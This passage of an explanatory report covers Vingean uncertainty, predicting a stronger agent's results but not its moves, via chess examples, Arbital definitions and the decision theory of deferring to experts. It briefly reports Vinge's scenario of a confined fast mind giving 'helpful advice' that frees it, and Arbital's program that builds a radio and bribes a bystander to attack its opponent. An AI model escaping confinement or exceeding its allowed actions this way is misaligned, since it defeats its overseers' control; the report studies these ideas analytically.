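# Vingean uncertainty: trusting an agent whose actions one cannot predict

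## What Vingean uncertainty is and where the idea came from

Vingean uncertainty is being able to predict the outcome a more capable agent will reach, but not the actions it will take to get there. The usual example is chess. A beginner playing against a modern engine (a program that analyses positions and picks moves) will mostly guess its moves wrong, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a University at Buffalo talk, describes today's engines as vastly stronger than all human players, even on ordinary hardware. A world champion would guess more of the engine's moves than the beginner would, but would have about as little hope of winning.

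In this report, the truster is the less capable party, who has to decide whether to rely on the more capable party, the agent. Most people are trusters several times a week, with doctors, mechanics and pilots, and few of them could predict what the expert will do. The philosophical question is what could justify such reliance, given that the truster cannot check each of the agent's choices against her own.

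### A story nobody could write

The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. After his story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966, he wanted to write a sequel, which he considered the important one, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, reproduces his later account. John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected the attempt with a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge had simply extrapolated technology and arrived at a character whose thoughts he could not supply, and he concluded that history would reach a similar point once such minds existed.

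Campbell's objection applies only to the particular words and plans of a character much smarter than the author. Any competent novelist can write that the amplified man made a fortune or talked his way out of prison. But to show how he did it, the novelist has to invent the plan or the speech, and an author who could invent the plans of a much greater mind would already have such a mind.

Vinge first wrote about the idea of a technological singularity in a short piece for *Omni* in January 1983, according to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He set it out in full ten years later at a symposium on space and technology in Ohio. NASA's *Vision 21* lists him as one of the four keynote speakers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce intelligence greater than human, and said he would be surprised if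 this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt it first. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they met an "opaque wall" much nearer the present.

He also distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind that runs like a human one but much faster, from strong superhumanity, which would involve more than speed. He illustrated the difference with a dog, doubting that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time would produce a single human insight. Someone trusting a merely faster agent could in principle reconstruct its reasoning given enough time, but she might never be able to do so for a strongly superhuman one.

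The same essay makes a confident prediction about minds faster than ours, though people have often read the passages above as a claim of ignorance. Vinge argued that nobody could safely keep such a mind locked up, and he asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, he wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He could predict the escape without knowing what the advice would be, and this pattern of predicting an outcome but not the means was later named after him.

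In September 1998, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, spent two weeks discussing Vinge's idea. One of them, Hal Finney, responded to the popular comparison between humans facing posthumans and insects facing humans. His post opens the collection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. He observed that insects predict people rather well in the ways that matter to insects. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, some of whom do want to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived around people. None of these insects understands human thought, but their built-in picture of the world still gets a few useful things right. Finney suggested that people might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about minds far beyond their own.

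Vinge's reply was milder than his 1993 essay. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances, which leaves room for some understanding. He added that he enjoyed speculating about the world afterwards, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Neither he nor Finney said which things would stay predictable, or why.

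### From ignorance to partial knowledge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a contributor to the 1998 exchange, had parodied the whole debate in the style of the King James Bible. In the parody, Vinge calls the singularity "self-referential, and thus unknowable". Yudkowsky gave a more careful answer in a blog post called "Expected Creative Surprises", published on 24 October 2008, when he was working on how to make advanced AI safe. *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises*, a later repost for discussion, summarizes the post's claim that the unpredictability of intelligence is a special kind of surprise, quite unlike noise, in which unpredictable actions go together with predictable outcomes.

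In the next day's post, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what such a belief amounts to. He believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays brilliantly, but he is far too weak a player to foresee Kasparov's moves, so the belief might be no more than total ignorance. He compares Kasparov with a "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for the world title. To guess either man's next move, Yudkowsky can only look for the best move he himself can find, so in any given position he would name the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player would therefore be empty if it were a belief about moves.

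His answer is that it is a belief about how the game will end. The final position of every finished game falls into one of three classes: Kasparov has won, Mr. G has won, or the game is drawn. (He counts resignation as a move into a lost position.) Thinking Kasparov is stronger means putting more probability on the first class, and the degree of the belief is the amount put there. For example, a spectator who thinks the two men are equal might give each a 30 per cent chance of winning and leave 40 per cent for a draw. Then a friend tells her who Kasparov is, and she moves to 60 per cent for Kasparov, 10 for Mr. G and 30 for a draw. Her guesses about individual moves stay the same, so everything she has learned is in the change to her probabilities for the outcome.

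The prediction "Kasparov wins" fits a huge number of final positions and doesn't specify how he will reach them. It still has some content, because it rules out a huge number of other positions and fails if the game ends in one of those. A single game provides little evidence about whether a 60 per cent forecast is accurate, but a long series provides much more. Elo ratings, which measure chess players' strength, are based on such series.

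In Yudkowsky's other example, he is visiting a strange city and a local friend drives him to the airport. He cannot tell at each junction whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he was sure before he got in that they would arrive. He finds this odd, and explains why by comparing it with two ordinary ways of predicting. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from where they are now and running a model forward, step by step. Someone who knows that a coin on a table turns over once a minute can calculate which face will show after a hundred minutes without working through each step, but she could use the same rule to find the face at every minute in between. The passenger can predict the destination but none of the turns, and he doesn't even need to know where in the city the drive begins.

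One reader, commenting under the post, thought the oddness was exaggerated. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, he wrote, you know how warm the room will be for as long as you like, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The result is predictable because the device selects its actions to produce it. He is right that this isn't mysterious, but the examples differ in why prediction fails. The thermostat's owner and the passenger lack information, and could predict quite well if they had a weather forecast and a map, respectively. The chess beginner can see the whole board but can't work out what follows from it, and the term "Vingean" properly applies to her case.

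### Three definitions

Yudkowsky's posts described the phenomenon, and the Arbital pages later named its parts. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the negative half, that in domains too complex for perfect play, a less capable party cannot predict a more capable agent's exact moves. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers wanted it to play better than they did, which meant they could no longer predict its moves without a machine's help. If they could have, they could have copied its moves and played as well themselves. The principle is limited to complex domains because a very simple game may leave no room for surprise. In noughts and crosses, for example, an adult who knows the perfect replies can follow any opponent, however brilliant.

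Vingean uncertainty adds the positive half. As one's estimate of an agent's ability rises, one grows less sure of its next action and more sure of its final result. Suppose a casual player in a park takes the stranger opposite for a beginner. She leaves a pawn undefended and fully expects him to grab it, and she thinks the game could go either way. Then a passer-by greets the stranger as a master. She no longer knows what he will do about the pawn, and she is now fairly certain that she will lose. A single piece of news has moved her two beliefs in opposite directions. Deep Blue's programmers were in a similar position, since they knew that the machine chose its moves in order to win and searched well enough to do it. Arbital presents this expressly as a rejection of the view that we can know nothing about minds greater than our own. (Reasoning of this sort about what will follow from running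 an agent, without knowledge of its exact future actions, goes by the name of Vingean reflection.)

The third term, logical omniscience, is the idealised ability to know every logical consequence of what one believes. Nobody has it, which is why a person can be in this state at all. In chess, for example, the rules determine whether White can force a win from any given position, but a person can know the rules without knowing the answer. A real beginner cannot work the game out from the board, as a logically omniscient one could, so she can learn something about the likely result from her opponent's reputation that her guesses about his moves leave out. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent that picks its moves at random from those same guesses, and whom she would expect to beat.

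### Reliance, trust and what a truster has to judge

The beginner who is sure that the engine will win has no reason to be pleased, because she expects her own defeat. If the same engine were advising her against someone else, she would have the same opinion of its ability but feel quite differently about its moves. Relying on an agent means expecting a certain result from it and planning accordingly, while trusting it means expecting a result that serves one's own interests.

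Most philosophers who distinguish trust from reliance start from Annette Baier's 1986 work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, Baier held that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray her. For Baier, I trust you when I count on you to act out of goodwill towards me, and not merely from habit or self-interest. Critics reply that we trust strangers without assuming they bear us any goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's alternative, in which trust depends on the other party having made a commitment. It also quotes Karen Jones, who allows that artificial agents can be trusted: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted."

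The thinner sense of trust, in which one expects a result that serves the truster, takes no side in this dispute and leaves open whether a chess program or a language model could betray anyone in Baier's full sense. It is close to what Paul Faulkner calls predictive trust, which is reliance combined with a belief that the other party will take care of the matter. One part of Baier's account still applies directly. She holds that trusting others means leaving them some discretion, and that the more one monitors and constrains them, the less one is trusting them. A truster under Vingean uncertainty has less choice than most about how much discretion to leave, because even if she watches every move the agent makes, watching is a weak check when she cannot tell a good move from a bad one.

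She can still form a view of the agent. In the example of the drive to the airport, Yudkowsky says he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there, and knows the city. More generally, a truster has to judge the agent's goal, its ability, and whether the present situation resembles those in which it has succeeded before.

Strong evidence of an agent's ability may reveal almost nothing about its goal. Arbital gives the example of discovering a giant alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables and well-made pipes in it might infer that its builders were cleverer than any human, since these are efficient ways to carry power and keep a shape whatever the power is for. She would still know almost nothing about the machine's purpose. Greater ability is then not reassuring, because it makes the agent more likely to achieve its goal,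 including one the truster would hate. This problem rarely arises in chess, because the rules define winning and everyone assumes that the players want to win. The passenger, however, has to judge for himself what his friend wants, and he does so without noticing.

The last judgement is about how well an agent fits its surroundings. Yudkowsky describes the friend's knowledge of the city as a relation between the two. The same man with the same intentions would be less likely to reach his destination in a town he had never seen, and the passenger could not work out how much less likely from his hundred successful drives at home. A record can also go out of date, even when the game is the same. Boyd, in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, recalls that Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996. A spectator who relied on that result would have wrongly predicted that he would win a year later,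 when he lost.

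## The argument that moves are unpredictable while results are not

According to the remark about Deep Blue, its programmers could have played as well as it did if they had been able to foresee its moves. The remark summarizes a step-by-step argument, which this report calls the imitation argument.

1. Suppose that a beginner can predict, unaided and in time to use the answer, what Deep Blue would play in any position.
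2. Whenever it is her turn in a game of her own, she can then work out what Deep Blue would do in her place, and do it.
3. Someone who makes all of Deep Blue's moves gets all of Deep Blue's results, so she plays as well as it does.
4. But she is a beginner, and plays far worse.
5. So there are positions in which she cannot predict its move.

For the argument to work, she must be able to predict what Deep Blue would play in any position, including the ones she faces herself, and not just how it would respond to her mistakes. The argument also assumes that she can carry out a move once she knows it. This is safe to assume in chess, where anyone can move a piece, but a spectator might know exactly where a tennis champion will serve and still be unable to hit the serve. The argument therefore applies to other skills only so far as they consist in choosing well.

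In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turns the same reasoning into a proof about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. He argues that if a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, and that would make her as smart as the system. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

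The proof works if being smart depends only on which decisions one makes. If it also depends on speed, a person could match every decision more slowly and still be less smart, without contradiction. Even where the proof works, it rules out only predicting every decision, so a person could still predict all but one. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can predict such a system "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

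Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy claims more than he has proved. His rule of thumb is that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program can baffle people while being less competent than they are, if it searches a part of the problem that people find hard to handle. Many anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description, so a surprising agent isn't necessarily a capable one. Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This follows only if guaranteeing anything about a system requires foreseeing each of its actions. But a programmer who builds a chess program that can output only legal moves knows that it will never make an illegal one, without foreseeing any of its moves.

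### Pencil and paper, forced moves and noughts and crosses

A reader commenting on Arbital's statement of Vinge's principle asked whether one could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program by hand. In principle one could. But if a program examines a million positions before each move, a person examining one a minute without stopping would need almost two years to predict a single move. The reader admitted that the time made this unfeasible, but thought it showed that the machine was merely faster than people and not really better at chess.

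He may be right about the word "better", but that makes no difference to someone who has to act this afternoon. The person with the pencil is also running the program very slowly, not predicting it in the ordinary sense, since she learns the move only when the program selects it. Arbital allows for this in its version of the principle, which is only that the programmers could not predict the moves without a machine's help.

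The physicist Michael Nielsen drew a related distinction on a mailing list in the summer of 1998. In *Re: The Singularity*, Nielsen (1998) objected that although all universal computers can compute the same functions, they may need very different physical resources to do it. The next day he gave the example of a quantum computer. If such machines are as efficient as people presume, no ordinary computer that fits in our universe could simulate even one of modest size. The economist Robin Hanson had asked whether this was the kind of incomprehensibility that would stop us from seeing anything beyond the singularity, and Nielsen agreed that it was not. Someone who cannot simulate a machine can still know that it will factor a large number correctly, since anyone can check the answer by multiplying.

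Some moves are easy to predict. A player in check may have only one legal move, and a player whose queen is captured will usually recapture if he can. The imitation argument allows for such moves, because it shows only that the beginner must fail somewhere, not that she fails often. If she could predict 95 per cent of Deep Blue's moves, she would make two mistakes on average over a game of 40 moves, and would make none about 13 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power 40). If she played the moves she predicted, those two mistakes might well lose her the game. She could therefore predict most of Deep Blue's moves and still be a much weaker player, especially if the moves she misses are the ones that decide games.

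The argument does not apply to noughts and crosses, because both sides can know the best play. It depends on how much room a problem leaves for improvement. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* counts a problem as rich if more computing power keeps producing better solutions than the best so far. A combination lock is very hard but not rich in this sense, because nothing about a wrong number indicates whether the next guess is closer, so a genius who has to guess does little better than anyone else.

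However, even a simple game takes place in a complicated world. Arbital describes a program that cannot win at noughts and crosses on the board, but turns some of its transistors into a radio, connects to the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but it illustrates a limit on calling the game "closed". The human player knows every move in the game, but she can predict the program only if it has no other moves available.

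### RandomBlue

The argument so far concerns only the moves, but the truster also claims to know the result. That knowledge is not contained in her guesses about the moves, even though a game consists only of moves. Arbital's RandomBlue, an imaginary opponent that draws its moves from those guesses, shows this.

On each turn, a player facing Deep Blue writes down a probability for every move it might make. These probabilities can be well calibrated however little she knows. If there are 20 legal moves and she gives each of them 5 per cent, the moves she rates at 5 per cent will happen 5 per cent of the time. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations about each opponent's next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

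Suppose she is a club player, good enough to punish a gross mistake, and her lists are much better than the uniform one. Suppose also that each draw still has a 10 per cent chance of being a blunder that loses the game. RandomBlue will get through 40 moves without a blunder about 1.5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power 40), and will more likely than not have blundered by its seventh move. Deep Blue hardly ever blunders, even though her forecasts for it are identical.

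Her forecasts for Deep Blue can still be correct, because she can't tell a blunder from a brilliant move. Suppose that in each position one move looks odd to her, and she gives it an 11 per cent chance because engines have surprised her before. Deep Blue plays the odd move only when that move is strong, which is in 11 per cent of positions. RandomBlue plays it just as often, but regardless of whether it is strong. In 89 per cent of the cases where RandomBlue plays the odd move, it is a blunder, and 89 per cent of 11 per cent is roughly the 10 per cent above. Her forecasts are correct about how often each opponent will play an odd move, but they don't cover whether those moves will be good.

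How she should respond to a surprising move depends on which opponent made it. Suppose she thinks that the obvious move would keep the game level and that the odd one would give away a knight. If Deep Blue plays the odd move, she knows that it compared the two and rated this one higher. The obvious move may have been worse than she believed, but Deep Blue also rated the odd move above every other move on the board. The sacrifice therefore more likely leads to something she has missed, and she should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the odd move, she has learned only which move was randomly selected, and she can take the knight and feel better about the game.

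How much she should worry also depends on what else Deep Blue could have played. If it has several safe moves and offers a knight anyway, she should suspect a trap. If its position is already lost, it may have nothing better to try, so the same offer is much weaker evidence of a trap.

Strictly speaking, her beliefs are inconsistent. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each conditional on the moves before it. The probability that her opponent wins is the sum of these products over all the games the opponent wins. If her list is the same for both opponents in every position, and she plays the same way against both, the two sums must be equal, so she cannot consistently expect to lose to one and beat the other.

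She can hold two conflicting beliefs, one about the moves and one about the result, because there are far too many possible games for anyone to do the sum. If she were logically omniscient, she would know which odd moves were strong and write that into her lists, and RandomBlue, drawing from them, would play about as well as Deep Blue. Since she is not, she has to choose which belief to act on, and she should choose the one about the result. It draws on her knowledge that Deep Blue picks its moves in order to win and is good at picking them, which she has been unable to turn into forecasts of moves.

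### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

Many processes have predictable ends and unpredictable steps without involving any intelligence, so this pattern alone is not enough to show skill. Nobody can predict every toss of a fair coin, but the number of heads in a thousand tosses will fall between 470 and 530 about 95 per cent of the time. Nor can anyone calculate how a pinball will bounce off the bumpers, but it will eventually drop into the hole at the bottom.

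RandomBlue suggests a way to tell these cases apart. We can replace the real process with random draws from the forecasts of its individual steps and see whether the expected result changes. It doesn't change for the coin, because each forecast was 50–50, and random draws at 50–50 also produce about 500 heads. It also doesn't change for a simplified pinball machine, in which the ball always moves downwards and goes left or right at each pin with known chances. Anyone who has those chances can prove that the ball reaches the bottom. But replacing Deep Blue with RandomBlue changes its opponent's almost certain defeat into an almost certain win.

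Some less obvious cases in physics resemble the coin. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. Some of these systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn their exact state after a million steps is to run a million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a coarser description, without the small details, can still be predictable. They derive their coarse predictions from the rules that govern the steps, whereas the chess player does not derive her prediction about Deep Blue from her forecasts of its moves, which would lead her to the wrong answer.

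An optimising process takes steps that depend on facts the observer lacks, in a way that favours a particular result. A thermostat is a simple example. Its owner may know only that the heating will be on for a third of the night. If he switched the heating on at random for the same length of time, the room would be too hot in mild weather and too cold in a frost. The thermostat keeps the room at 20°C because it responds to the temperature when he is not there to read it. Deep Blue similarly responds to consequences of its moves that its opponent cannot work out.

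This also explains why an optimising process can recover from interference. A ball that lodges behind a broken bumper stays there, although the hole is only a few inches away, and water doesn't climb one hill to descend a longer slope on the other side. But a driver who meets a closed road will turn round and drive away from the airport for a while to reach it. The passenger expects to arrive because he thinks his friend will find a way round most obstacles, including ones neither of them has thought of.

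The best explanation of a single move may then be the result it leads to. The Future of Life Institute makes this point about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, some of whose moves make sense only much later in the game. It compares the program to a time machine that follows a path to victory. AlphaGo computes its moves in the ordinary way. But to predict how its next move would differ from the winning one, an observer would have to find a weakness in the program, which a weaker player can seldom do.

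### What Vinge's critics expected to stay predictable

Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people in 1998 to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them before the open discussion began. Several disputed the claim that the world after the singularity would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued, in comments that Yampolskiy quotes at length, that quite a lot could be known about what a superintelligence would do. He expected it to begin colonising space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he thought one could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought much more detailed predictions might be possible, because people would build the first superintelligences and could influence their values. Each plausible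 set of values corresponds to what he called an attractor, a state of the world containing as much as possible of whatever those values favour. Because such powerful agents could bring the world into line with their values, someone who knew which values had prevailed would know roughly what the future would look like.

This is the same kind of prediction as "Kasparov wins", applied to the whole world, and it depends just as heavily on knowing what the player wants. Bostrom has to assume that the builders will succeed in passing on values they can name. If they fail, the world may settle into an attractor that no one has listed.

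In his reply, Nielsen granted that predictions would become much less reliable, and proposed to start by working out which outcomes could be excluded, for example because the laws of physics forbid them. Someone who knows that no signal can travel faster than light knows something about every agent, whatever its values and however clever it is. But such exclusions leave open nearly everything that a person making plans would want to know, including whether the agent will help her.

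Hanson had argued that once a creature reaches human-level thought, it can understand higher levels in at least a general way. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he found the more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He imagined a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but was supported by extraordinarily good intuition. By the time of *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

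Replying to Nielsen, Vinge recalled once suggesting that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and its success could be measured objectively. This suggestion predicts results but leaves the means open, although Vinge is best known for doubting that such predictions were possible. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach. The two men therefore agreed that a prediction about a superior mind might take this form, and differed mainly over how far its powers would extend.

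### Winning by means that nobody would recognise

A chess player facing a stronger opponent knows which moves are possible but has difficulty telling which are good. Outside games, the weaker party may not even know the possible moves. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all of its options in their minds, so that it can do things they had not thought of. In the stronger form, people would not see that the agent's solution worked even if someone showed it to them beforehand.

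Arbital's example is an eleventh-century householder who wants a cooler house. He might not think of running water from a nearby river over the surfaces of his rooms, but if a neighbour suggested it, he would see at once why it would work. A drawing of an air conditioner would mean nothing to him. *Strong uncontainability*, a reference entry on the stronger condition, explains that cleverness would not help him, because the machine relies on facts he has never heard of, such as the relation between a gas's pressure and temperature. Even if he happened to imagine the exact blueprint, he would have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

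The distinction matters to someone who wants to check an agent's plans before it acts. She can approve the river scheme by thinking about it, but she would have to learn some physics before she could approve the air conditioner the same way. She can still judge the air conditioner by whether the room feels cool, but that may not be the only result that matters. Yampolskiy observes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and thinks most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. The householder would notice the cool air, but not a slow leak of an odourless, poisonous refrigerant. This problem is easy to miss in the chess example, because only winning counts at the end of a game.

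It is uncertain how often people would really be in the householder's position. *Strong uncontainability* gives two reasons to expect it. First, some domains, including human psychology, are rich and only partly understood, and past ways of exploiting them have often come as a surprise. Second, people in the tenth century had no way to set limits on what the twentieth century would be able to do, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to have found the true laws of nature. Other domains do seem to be well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no mind, however able, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The entry also cites the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe, as weak evidence that even a sufficiently advanced mind could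 not travel faster than light, since their absence would be harder still to explain if it could.

These considerations point to different answers in different domains. The condition fails in noughts and crosses, for example, where nobody is uncontainable. Where it holds, it mainly affects the upper end of a forecast. The householder has no idea how comfortable a house could be, but he may still reasonably expect a twentieth-century engineer with the proper equipment to do at least as well as the river would.

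A related doubt, associated with the physicist David Deutsch, is that chess is a poor guide to creative work. A chess program searches possibilities that the rules have already fixed, whereas a scientist has to come up with ideas nobody has had yet. The imitation argument applies even more directly to ideas than to moves, because anyone who could predict in detail what a theory will contain would already have the theory. The results of such work may be unpredictable as well.

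Whether a result can be predicted depends on how it is described. Someone in the eleventh century could have understood the prediction "the house will be cool" without knowing any new physics, but could not have predicted that the solution would involve a compressor, because the word would have meant nothing to them. Readers likewise expect a favourite novelist's next book to be good without knowing its plot. Such forecasts deserve less confidence than forecasts about chess, where the possible results are known. Writers sometimes abandon their books, and a research problem may have no solution. Someone who asks a superior mind for a cure may not know whether one exists, and if none does, the mind's great ability will not help.

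Even in chess, the imitation argument establishes less than its usual version suggests. Suppose a programmer reverses Deep Blue's aim, so that it searches as thoroughly as before for ways to get itself checkmated. The beginner could not predict these moves either, because if she could, she could copy them and become equally good at losing. The argument applies to any agent that is better than she is at whatever it is doing. It shows that she will fail to foresee some of the agent's choices where she doesn't know the best play. To know which result to expect, she needs separate evidence of what the agent is trying to do and how well it can do it.

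## When it is rational to let a better-informed party decide

A truster who has formed a view of an agent's goal and ability still has to decide whether to let it act for her. Philosophers have mostly studied an easier version, in which the agent is a better-informed expert who shares her goals, such as a weather forecaster. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) works out what she has to believe about such an expert before she should prefer the expert's decisions to her own, though she doesn't have to predict what those decisions will be.

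### Why she can't always copy the expert

The obvious rule is to adopt the expert's opinion on learning what it is. If the forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, the truster should think so too. Philosophers call this rule Reflection:

P(rain | the expert's probability of rain is t) = t

The same must hold for every other proposition. Reflection fails when experts are unsure of their own expertise, as good experts often are. Dorst and colleagues call such experts modest. Dorst gives an example in *Evidence*. You and Imani sit on a panel, and one of you is the expert. Imani is certain that she is, while you think it equally likely to be either of you. Suppose you learn that the expert, whoever that is, assigns a probability of 1/2 to Imani being the expert. According to Reflection, you should do the same. But Imani would have assigned it 1, so you must be the expert, and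 the probability that Imani is the expert should be 0.

The same problem arises with any modest expert. A modest person doubts that she is the expert, so anyone who supposes that she is cannot also adopt all of her opinions. Nobody with consistent probabilities can therefore satisfy Reflection and still think that the expert might be modest.

One popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that she was the expert. This is consistent, but it permits deference to people who are reliably wrong. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and the expert always gives the correct box a probability of only 20 per cent. Anyone who learned her opinion could work out where the prize was, and so could she if she learned that she was the expert. The two would then agree, so a truster who starts at 50–50 satisfies New Reflection. But the expert would always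 choose the wrong box. If a correct guess wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1, letting her choose is certain to lose 1, while the truster's own guess would break even on average.

### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their account, to defer to an expert is to prefer giving her "power of attorney" over any decision at all, so that her opinions settle it and one's own do not. They then ask what a truster must believe to have this preference, and the answer is a condition they call total trust. On learning that the expert's estimate of some quantity X is at least t, the truster must herself expect X to be at least t:

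E[X | the expert's estimate of X ≥ t] ≥ t

Here E is the truster's own expectation, and the inequality must hold for every quantity and every t. So if she learns that an estimate of a quantity is at most t, her own expectation of that quantity must also be at most t. The quantity might be tomorrow's rainfall or the profit from an investment. A proposition counts as a quantity that is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and an estimate of that quantity is a probability.

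An inequality avoids the problem with Imani. Learning that the expert's figure is exactly one half counts against Imani's claim, because the figure might have been 1. Learning that it is at least one half only rules out lower figures, so it gives even a modest expert no reason to lower her own. For example, suppose the expert assigns the correct box a probability of 90 per cent if the prize is on the left and 80 per cent if it is on the right. She is modest because she is uncertain where the prize is, so she is also uncertain which of these two opinions is the expert one. A truster at 50–50 can still totally trust her, because the expert is closer to the truth than the truster wherever the prize is.

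Dorst had conjectured that trusting an expert about propositions was enough. He and his co-authors refuted this with a counterexample they found by computer. A gamble pays 29 in one situation, loses 3 in a second and loses 13 in a third. The truster gives these situations probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent, so she expects to lose 0.26. The gamble looks profitable on each of the three opinions the expert might hold, so the expert is certain to accept it. The truster trusts this expert about every proposition, but she would be wrong to hand over the decision. Total trust rules out such cases because it also covers the value of the gamble.

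### Two equivalent conditions

Dorst and colleagues prove that a truster should prefer to let the expert make every decision for her if and only if she totally trusts the expert. The proof is simple when the decision is whether to accept a gamble and declining is worth 0.

1. The expert accepts when her estimate of the gamble's value is at least 0.
2. In those cases the truster, who totally trusts her, also expects the gamble to be worth at least 0. Accepting is therefore no worse than declining.
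3. In all other cases the expert's estimate is negative and the truster expects the gamble to be worth 0 or less. Declining is therefore no worse than accepting.
4. So handing over the decision is at least as good as always accepting and at least as good as always declining. Before hearing from the expert, the truster has no other options.

The proof for longer menus is harder. For the converse, suppose that total trust fails. There might be an investment that the truster would expect to return only 90, even after learning that the expert's estimate was at least 100. Someone then offers a choice between the investment and a fixed 99. (If the expert might give an estimate between 99 and 100, we can move the fixed sum closer to 100.) The expert will choose the investment whenever her estimate is 100 or more. In those cases the truster will expect 90 when she could have had 99 for certain, so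 she should make this decision herself.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if people expect their best score from reporting the estimate they actually hold, as with squared error. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) gives a shorter proof that makes the link with decisions easier to see. Molinari scores a person's opinions by the gambles they would lead her to wrongly accept or decline, weighting each mistake by the amount at stake. An expert who is more accurate on every such score is one whose mistakes cost less, whatever the mix of gambles.

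The word "every" is essential here, because an adviser with a smaller average error can still be the wrong person to put in charge. Dorst and colleagues give an example, retold here as a detective story. The truster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the butler is guilty, and a 10 per cent chance each for the cook and the gardener. If the butler did it, the detective will be only 60 per cent sure of that. If one of the others did it, he will know who. The truster expects the detective's estimate of whether the butler is innocent to have a squared error of 0.128, compared with 0.16 for her own, so she expects him to be more accurate by that measure. But he will always think there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the butler is innocent. If he could spend her money on a ticket that costs 0.30 and pays 1 if the butler is innocent, he would always buy it, and she would expect to lose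 0.10.

### A forecaster who is slightly overconfident

*Local Trust*, a post in *Deference and Delegation*, an online series that presents the paper informally, describes a forecaster called Alice. She gives only four forecasts, and the truster believes the following about them:

| Alice's probability of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains | Share of all days: rain | Share of all days: dry |
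|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% | 0.067 | 0 |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% | 0.233 | 0.100 |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% | 0 | 0.200 |

Before she hears a forecast, the truster's probability of rain is 40 per cent, the sum of the fourth column. If she learns that Alice's figure is at least 75 per cent, hers becomes 75 per cent, because Alice is that confident on 40 days in every 100 and it rains on 30 of those 40. If she learns that Alice's figure is at most 25 per cent, hers falls to about 17 per cent. Her probability also falls within the bound at every other threshold, so she totally trusts Alice about rain. But if she learns that Alice's figure is exactly 75 per cent, hers becomes 70 per cent, so she doesn't satisfy Reflection. This failure doesn't depend on Alice being modest, since Alice may be completely sure of herself.

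Suppose the truster will be offered a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry, and she must decide beforehand whether to let Alice answer for her. (The post leaves the stakes open, and the sums here and in the rest of the Alice example are this report's own.) If the truster decides alone, accepting is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.20, so she declines and gets 0. Alice accepts when her forecast is 75 or 100 per cent. The bet then wins on 0.3 of all days and loses on 0.1, so letting Alice decide is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.20.

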